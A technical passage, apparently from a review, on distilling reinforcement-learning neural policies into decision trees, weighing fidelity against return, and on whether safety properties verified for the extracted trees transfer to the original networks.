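A penalty for disagreement can also serve value alone. *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion* fits a tree to recordings of the black box by minimising

Σ_s [ −A_B(s, π_W(s)) + α · 1[π_W(s) ≠ π_B(s)] ]

Here A_B(s, a) = Q_B(s, a) − V_B(s) is the advantage of action a, so the first term measures the expected return lost through a disagreement. VIPER's weight uses the worst available action, whereas this term uses the action the tree takes.

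This makes a difference in Bastani and colleagues' corridor of 21 squares, where a one-leaf tree does far better by always going right than by always going left. On the ten squares that the oracle visits, always going left disagrees with the oracle once and loses 33 points, while always going right disagrees ten times and loses no points. The two losses are therefore 33 + α and 10α, so the method correctly chooses to go right as long as α is below about 3.7.

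The recordings contain only the black box's states, so the penalty keeps the tree close to those states by discouraging disagreement with the black box. The researchers tried five settings of α and kept the one with the highest return, which confirms that value was the goal.

On three classic control tasks with six tree sizes each, the version with the penalty but no resampling got a higher return than plain cloning in 11 of the 18 comparisons, a lower return in six and the same return in one. Choosing α by return gave the penalty version some advantage.

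A test on Pong compared the policies' scores and the states they visited. A tree trained only on recordings of the network, using the new objective with VIPER's resampling, scored a perfect 21. The standard VIPER tree performed about as well, but the states it visited were much further from the network's, at a distance of 0.34 compared with 0.09 for the new method. A VIPER tree trained without data from its own runs stayed about as close to the network's states as the new method did, but scored −7.6. In this test, visiting similar states did not guarantee a similar score, or the reverse.

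Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025), in *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, derive a related objective from a bound on the lost value:

J(π_W) − J(π_B) ≥ Σ_s d_B(s) Σ_a π_W(a|s) · A_B(s, a) − γ / (2(1 − γ)³) · D²

Here, d_B weights states by the black box's discounted visits, and D is the largest difference between the two policies in any state. The first term on the right is the white box's average advantage over the black box, which is usually negative. The second term accounts for the other states the white box will visit.

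The bound is too loose to give a useful guarantee. With γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1 per step, no policy can earn more than 100 points, but the bound multiplies D² by 495,000. The second term stays below one point only if D is below about 0.0014. The algorithm therefore replaces D² with a sum of squared differences in action probabilities and gives it a weight of 0.01 or 0.001.

Dispoto and colleagues used this to fit linear policies, which choose actions from weighted sums of the inputs. In one test, a network balanced a pole by choosing among 100 actions, many of which applied the same force. Including the advantage made returns higher on average and less variable, probably because plain cloning penalises the copy for picking a different action with the same effect. Plain cloning did well enough on a version of Mountain Car, where small errors matter less.

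### Compromise, or fidelity with priorities?

One way to classify these objectives is to ask whether anything can score better than an exact copy. If nothing can, the objective is a form of fidelity, however it weights the disagreements. Suppose the black box in the six-square corridor makes one mistake, which is to go left on square 1 and fall down the stairwell. The objectives treat square 1 differently:

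- Plain agreement makes the white box copy the mistake.
- VIPER ignores the square, because the black box already takes the worst action there and the weight is zero.
- The advantage of going right is 7 − (−11) = 18 points, so an advantage objective corrects the mistake.

This requires the true values, but in practice they usually come from the network itself. The policy-improvement method assumes that the network's action probabilities follow from its Q-values, with

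π_B(a|s) = exp(Q_B(s, a)) / Σ_a′ exp(Q_B(s, a′)) and V_B(s) = log Σ_a′ exp(Q_B(s, a′))

Subtracting V_B from Q_B then gives A_B(s, a) = log π_B(a|s). The action with the highest advantage is always the network's most likely action, so the method never rewards a tree for correcting the network. It only gives less weight to some disagreements than to others.

Agreement weighted by values like these still measures fidelity, but it counts some states more than others. Dispoto and colleagues say they aim for a policy that resembles the expert as closely as possible, especially where the choice of action matters. Bewley's framework allows for this, because F_interesting can focus on states that critically influence the return. Readers need to know about the weights, though, since a small tree may describe the network's high-stakes decisions well but its routine ones badly.

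FIPE is a compromise between fidelity and value. It counts the return the white box earns, so a tree that outperforms the black box can score higher than an exact copy if η is small enough.

### Running the white box as a test of fidelity

Bewley's advice never to run a white box built for interpretation is too strict. A gap in return proves that the two policies act differently, and it also sets a minimum on how many runs contain a disagreement. If returns lie between 0 and R,

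share of runs with a disagreement ≥ |J(π_B) − J(π_W)| / R

If a network scores 500 out of 500 in every run of a pole-balancing task and the tree extracted from it averages 400, the two must disagree at some point in at least 20% of the tree's runs.

A low score can reveal harmful disagreements between an extracted policy and the original agent, but a high score is not evidence of fidelity. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* reports a tree that outscored the original agent on the Atari game RoadRunner while agreeing with it on only 54.7% of states. On Ms. Pac-Man, a logistic regression agreed with its agent on 82.9% of states but scored badly, a sign that some of the remaining disagreements lose a lot of reward or lead to unfamiliar states.

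Dispoto and colleagues extracted a linear policy from a trading agent. The policy made satisfactory profits and followed a simple rule: buy when the best buying offers exceed the best selling offers in volume, and sell when the reverse is true. But the original agent relied on most of its inputs, according to its own importance scores. It may follow the simple rule, or it may have a more complicated strategy that happens to earn about as much. Either would explain the similar profits, but comparing the two policies' trades one by one would show which is right.

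A low return doesn't make a white box useless for interpretation either. The earlier tree still predicted 99% of the black box's actions on the road, even though its errors on the other 1% mattered enough that it drifted off the road in 63% of its runs.

### A floor instead of a weighted sum

Some people need both measures. A company might want to replace a network with a readable controller but keep the network's behavior, because the operators have learned to work with it. It could look for the most faithful tree that earns at least a minimum return. The company can justify that minimum from the task, but it can't justify a value of η that way.

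A floor can also select trees that no weighted sum would choose. Suppose there are three candidates:

| Tree | Agreement | Return |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 50 |
| B | 85% | 60 |
| C | 65% | 90 |

Suppose each tree's score is its return plus η times its agreement percentage. Tree B then beats A only when η is below 1 and beats C only when η is above 1.5, so B never scores highest, whatever the value of η. But if the company needs a return of at least 60 and otherwise wants the most familiar behaviour, B is the right choice.

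Ringer and Tokic use a floor when they prune trees, although they trade return against size instead of fidelity. A pruned tree must earn at least

R_min,i = min(max(R_{i−1} − Δ, Φ), Γ)

where R_{i−1} is the previous tree's reward, Δ is the largest drop allowed in one round, Φ is the lowest acceptable reward overall, and Γ is the original tree's reward minus Δ. Suppose the original tree earns 200, Δ is 10 and Φ is 160. The first pruned tree must earn at least 190. If it earns 192, the next must earn at least 182, and no later tree may fall below 160. The cap Γ means that a tree which happens to earn 230 doesn't raise the requirement above 190.

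Any such floor relies on noisy estimates. With a standard deviation of 90 between episodes, similar to the less variable of their LunarLander trees, a test of 100 episodes has a standard error of 9. A tree whose true average is 155 would then pass a floor of 160 about 29% of the time. A search that tests many trees will pass some that are below the floor, so the final tree needs to be tested again on new episodes.

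Setting a minimum return avoids an arbitrary weighting of fidelity against return, but the resulting tree may still be unsuitable for interpreting the black box. If the minimum is no higher than the black box's own return, an exact copy meets it, and the minimum matters only because the tree is too small to copy the black box exactly. A higher minimum rules out an exact copy. Ringer and Tokic's LunarLander network scored 149, so requiring its tree to score 200 would force the tree to leave out some of the network's mistakes, which someone interpreting the network would want to find.

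## Does a property proved of the white box hold for the black box?

A white box can be simple enough that a computer can prove properties of it, such as that it never crashes. If the white box replaces the black box, the proof applies to the controller in use. If the black box stays in control, the proof covers only runs in which the two policies always agree, and typical fidelity is too low to guarantee that they do so in most runs.

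### What Bastani and colleagues proved

Bastani and colleagues' most complete proof about a VIPER tree is for a toy version of Pong, in which the ball bounces off the top and sides of the screen and the player moves a paddle along the bottom. The network averaged the maximum score of 250 over 50 test games, and a 31-node tree extracted from it also played perfectly.

To prove that the tree never misses the ball, it is enough to show that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps, because the same argument then applies again. The ball moves in straight lines between bounces and the tree only compares numbers with thresholds, so a set of linear conditions can describe each step. Bastani and colleagues gave these conditions to Z3, a program that searches for values satisfying them, and asked for a game in which the ball does not return within 40 steps,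 since the tree can't lose if no such game exists.

Z3 found that when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle moves back and forth and may miss it. Test games can easily fail to reveal such a flaw, since a tree that loses 1% of its games still has about a 60% chance of winning 50 in a row.

Bastani and colleagues found two repairs. One adds a test at the top of the tree that selects a safer action in the region where the tree had chosen badly. The other keeps the tree unchanged and lengthens the paddle from 8 units to 9. With either repair, Z3 proved that the tree never loses, provided the ball's vertical speed is at least one unit per step. Each check took under five seconds. They couldn't prove this for Atari Pong because they had no equations for that game's dynamics.

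Z3 proved in 1.5 seconds that a cart-pole tree with a single test keeps the pole up for the first ten steps, under a linear approximation of the physics. A second check was for stability, which means that the system settles at its resting point from any nearby state. Neither the extracted tree nor the network was stable, but both had perfect scores because the score requires only that the pole doesn't fall.

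They therefore extracted another tree from a different kind of controller, which calculates its actions from the equations of motion. This tree has one test and a linear formula in each leaf. Using a polynomial approximation of the physics, they proved in 3.9 seconds that the tree is stable from every state whose four variables all lie within 0.03 of zero, but this proof does not apply to the original network.

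It took under 2.9 seconds at each of five random states to calculate how far the inputs to the 769-node Atari Pong tree could change without changing its action. The same calculation for a neural network took between 12 and 649 seconds at four of the states and hadn't finished after an hour at the fifth. That neural network was newly trained on numerical inputs, whereas the tree was extracted from a network that takes the screen image as input. The comparison therefore shows that trees are faster to check, but not that the tree is as robust as the network it came from.

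### Bewley's charge

According to Bewley, Bastani and colleagues analysed the extracted tree to prove that the black box itself is stable and robust. Bewley doubts that this inference is valid, because the tree learned from the states it visits (d_W), which may not represent the states the black box visits (d_B).

The charge doesn't match what Bastani and colleagues wrote, because they attribute each property to a tree and wanted trees that could be used instead of networks. They note that the network does not lose the toy Pong game that the tree lost, but that they cannot tell whether it loses others. The stability result can't be about the network, since they had found the network unstable.

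A mismatch between d_W and d_B doesn't weaken a proof about the tree, because the proof covers every state that meets its assumptions, whatever data the tree learned from. The mismatch matters only if someone applies the result to the network, and Bewley is right to warn against doing that without further argument. The toy Pong game shows that flaws in the tree don't necessarily carry over to the network either.

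### When a guarantee does transfer

Suppose we have proved that the white box stays safe for T steps from every start state, whatever random events occur. Both policies are deterministic, and we give them the same start state and random events, such as gusts of wind. They then pass through the same states as long as they choose the same actions. If the black box never reaches a state where the white box would act differently, the two runs are identical and the black box stays safe too. The black box can therefore fail within T steps only in runs where the two policies disagree in at least one state it visits.

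Let ε_t be the probability that the policies disagree on step t of the black box's run, and let ε be the average of these probabilities, which is 1 − F_B. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, so

P(black box fails) ≤ P(at least one disagreement) ≤ ε_1 + … + ε_T = Tε

If the white box fails with probability p, the bound becomes p + Tε. This is the earlier result of Foster and colleagues on lost return, applied to the case where a safe run earns 1 point and an unsafe run earns none. The same reasoning gives the T²ε bound that Ross and Bagnell (2010) derived in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* for copies trained on recordings.

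The table shows the highest failure probability that the bound allows when the white box never fails.

| F_B | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10% | No guarantee | No guarantee |
| 99.9% | 1% | 10% | No guarantee |
| 99.99% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 99.999% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |

With 99% fidelity, the black box could still fail in every 100-step run. For example, it might drive exactly like the white box for 99 steps and then hit a wall where the white box would have stopped. Guaranteeing a failure probability of at most 1% over 100 steps requires 99.99% fidelity.

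The transferred guarantee is also weaker than the original proof because it is an average over start states, whereas the proof covers every start. ε depends on how often each start occurred when we measured it, so if the black box always fails from one rare start, the average may hardly change.

Some properties don't transfer in this way. Stability concerns behavior over unlimited time, so Tε grows without limit unless ε is zero. Robustness concerns inputs close to a given state, and the black box may never encounter those inputs in its runs. Even with an F_B of 100%, a tiny change in input might change the network's action but not the tree's.

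### Why F_W is not a simple substitute

VIPER aims for a high F_W, and we can use F_W in the bound if we measure it over the same number of steps, from the same starts and in the same environment. Foster and colleagues showed that the probability that a run contains a disagreement is the same whichever policy is in control, so under these conditions that probability is also at most T(1 − F_W).

These conditions are easy to break when only the black box will be deployed. Recordings of the deployed black box give F_B under real conditions. Measuring F_W requires putting the white box in control, usually in a simulator, and the result may not hold in the real environment if the simulator differs from it.

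F_W also doesn't measure how often the policies disagree in deployment. In the earlier parking example, F_W was 99% but F_B was 0%, so the tree predicted none of the deployed agent's decisions. This is consistent with the bound, which gives no guarantee at 1% disagreement over 100 steps.

### Sampling error in the disagreement rate

Nobody knows ε exactly, so the bound needs an upper confidence limit for it. If we test n independent states and find no disagreements, the 95% limit is about 3/n. To show that ε is at most 0.01%, we need about 30,000 states with no disagreements.

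A more general tool is Hoeffding's inequality, which *Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees* (2024) uses to bound the error of a simplified model of the environment from simulated runs. If ε̂ is the measured disagreement rate, then with probability 1 − δ

ε ≤ ε̂ + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

With 30,000 states and 95% confidence, the second term is 0.7 percentage points, which adds 71 percentage points to the failure bound over 100 steps. The inequality does not account for how little rates close to zero vary between samples, so an exact binomial limit is much tighter here.

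Both calculations assume independent states, but states from the same run are usually correlated, so counting whole runs is safer. If 300 recorded runs of the black box contain no disagreement, the probability of a disagreement in a new run is at most about 1%, with 95% confidence.

But those 300 runs also contain no failures, which supports the same 1% limit without any white box. In general, every failed run of the black box must contain a disagreement, so failed runs can't outnumber runs with disagreements. So if we have recordings of complete runs and can recognise a failure in them, counting failures directly always gives a bound at least as good as the transferred one. The proof still helps us investigate the black box, because we only have to look for the causes of failure in runs where the two policies disagree.

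### Drones verified through trees

In June 2026, Farooq and Iqbal published a paper in which they verified trees extracted from networks for teams of drones. The drones move on a 20-by-20 grid, exchange messages and try to capture three targets within 200 steps. Farooq and Iqbal fitted a tree for each drone to 100,000 state–action pairs. The 97.9% fidelity mentioned earlier is for teams of five, on 20,000 held-out pairs. Each tree had about 1,800 tests, which made it more useful for verification than for reading.

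They translated the trees into a model for PRISM, a program that calculates the probabilities of events in a random process. Unlike the trees, the model sometimes replaces a leaf's action with a random one, depending on how consistent the held-out data were at that leaf. To check for collisions, it follows two drones at a time and represents the others by random processes estimated from 1,000 further runs. If the collision probability for each pair is right, adding those of all ten pairs gives an upper limit on the probability of any collision in the team.

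Farooq and Iqbal report that 16 of 18 properties hold, including all five safety properties. This count may be wrong, because two of the 18 appear to describe the same event. One requires the team to capture at least three targets with at least 70% probability, and the other requires it to capture all targets with at least 50%. There are only three targets, and both properties cover the same 200 steps. Yet Farooq and Iqbal count the first as satisfied and the second as failed, because the probability of capturing all targets is 43.8%.

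The results apply to the tree-based model, and Farooq and Iqbal state that they do not verify the networks directly. They derive the Tε bound and call it vacuous, because it equals 200 × 0.021 = 4.2 and a probability cannot exceed 1. For a team of five drones the bound rises to 21, because a disagreement by any drone can change what the others do. Each tree would need 99.999% fidelity for the bound to add at most one percentage point to the team's failure probability.

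Sampling error makes little difference to this result. With 20,000 independent pairs, the 95% margin on the fidelity figure is about 0.2 percentage points. Even if the trees had matched the networks on every pair, the upper bound on the team's failure probability would still be about 15%.

Farooq and Iqbal therefore used simulation to test whether the proved properties held for the original networks. They ran the networks for 10,000 episodes and compared the results for six properties with the model's figures.

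| Property | Required | Tree-based model | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any collision | At most 1% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Crossing the boundary | At most 5% | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| Keeping a minimum distance | At least 95% | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| Capturing at least one target | At least 95% | 97.8% | 98.4% |
| Capturing all targets | At least 50% | 43.8% | 48.2% |
| Coordinated capture | At least 75% | 82.4% | 86.1% |

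The differences are small for the three safety properties and larger for the last two rows. All six are larger than their reported 95% margins, so chance alone probably doesn't explain them. The networks did better than the model in every case. Farooq and Iqbal found that only 7% of the disagreements occurred within two cells of another drone, which may explain why the collision figures are so close.

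The simulation is good evidence that the networks rarely collide, but it would be just as good without the trees. The claim that the model leaves a safe margin is weaker. Farooq and Iqbal conclude that the collision probability for seven drones would stay below 1%, but the error they allow, 0.08 percentage points for each of the 21 pairs, already adds up to 1.68 points.

The evidence also applies only to drones that start at random positions. Farooq and Iqbal point out that PRISM can check other starting positions without new trees. But the networks might then visit different states, so one would also have to remeasure fidelity and rerun the simulations.

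### Guarantees that do not depend on fidelity

If the white box matches the black box on every possible input, ε is zero and every property transfers, including stability and robustness. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) converts network controllers into exactly equivalent soft decision trees. Verifying the tree instead of the network was 21 times faster on Mountain Car and twice as fast on CartPole. Soft trees are harder to read than ordinary decision trees because their nodes test weighted sums of the inputs instead of single features.

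A verified white box can also protect the black box at run time. *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) extracts a simple program from a network, proves the program safe and runs it alongside the network. The program doesn't have to perform as well as the network. In toy Pong, for example, the network could move the paddle while the ball rises, and the repaired tree could take over while the ball falls. The player can't lose while the ball rises, and the proof covers every fall from the upper half of the screen, wherever the paddle is. This combination would never lose, even if the network and the tree disagreed on every step.

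The remaining option is to verify the network itself. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) describes tools that check single decisions, such as whether sensor noise could ever make a robot choose to go forward when an obstacle is directly ahead. Unlike F_B, these checks cover every input in the chosen region, including those the network has never encountered. Other tools map the inputs for which a network chooses unsafe actions. For a LunarLander network, approximate methods found about three quarters of the unsafe region in 12 to 85 seconds.

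Proving that a network stays safe over a whole run is much harder, because the possible states multiply with every step. Marzari and colleagues list long runs, rare failures, policies with memory and teams of agents among the open problems. For these problems, a tree may be the only policy anyone can verify, which is a reason to use the tree instead of the network.
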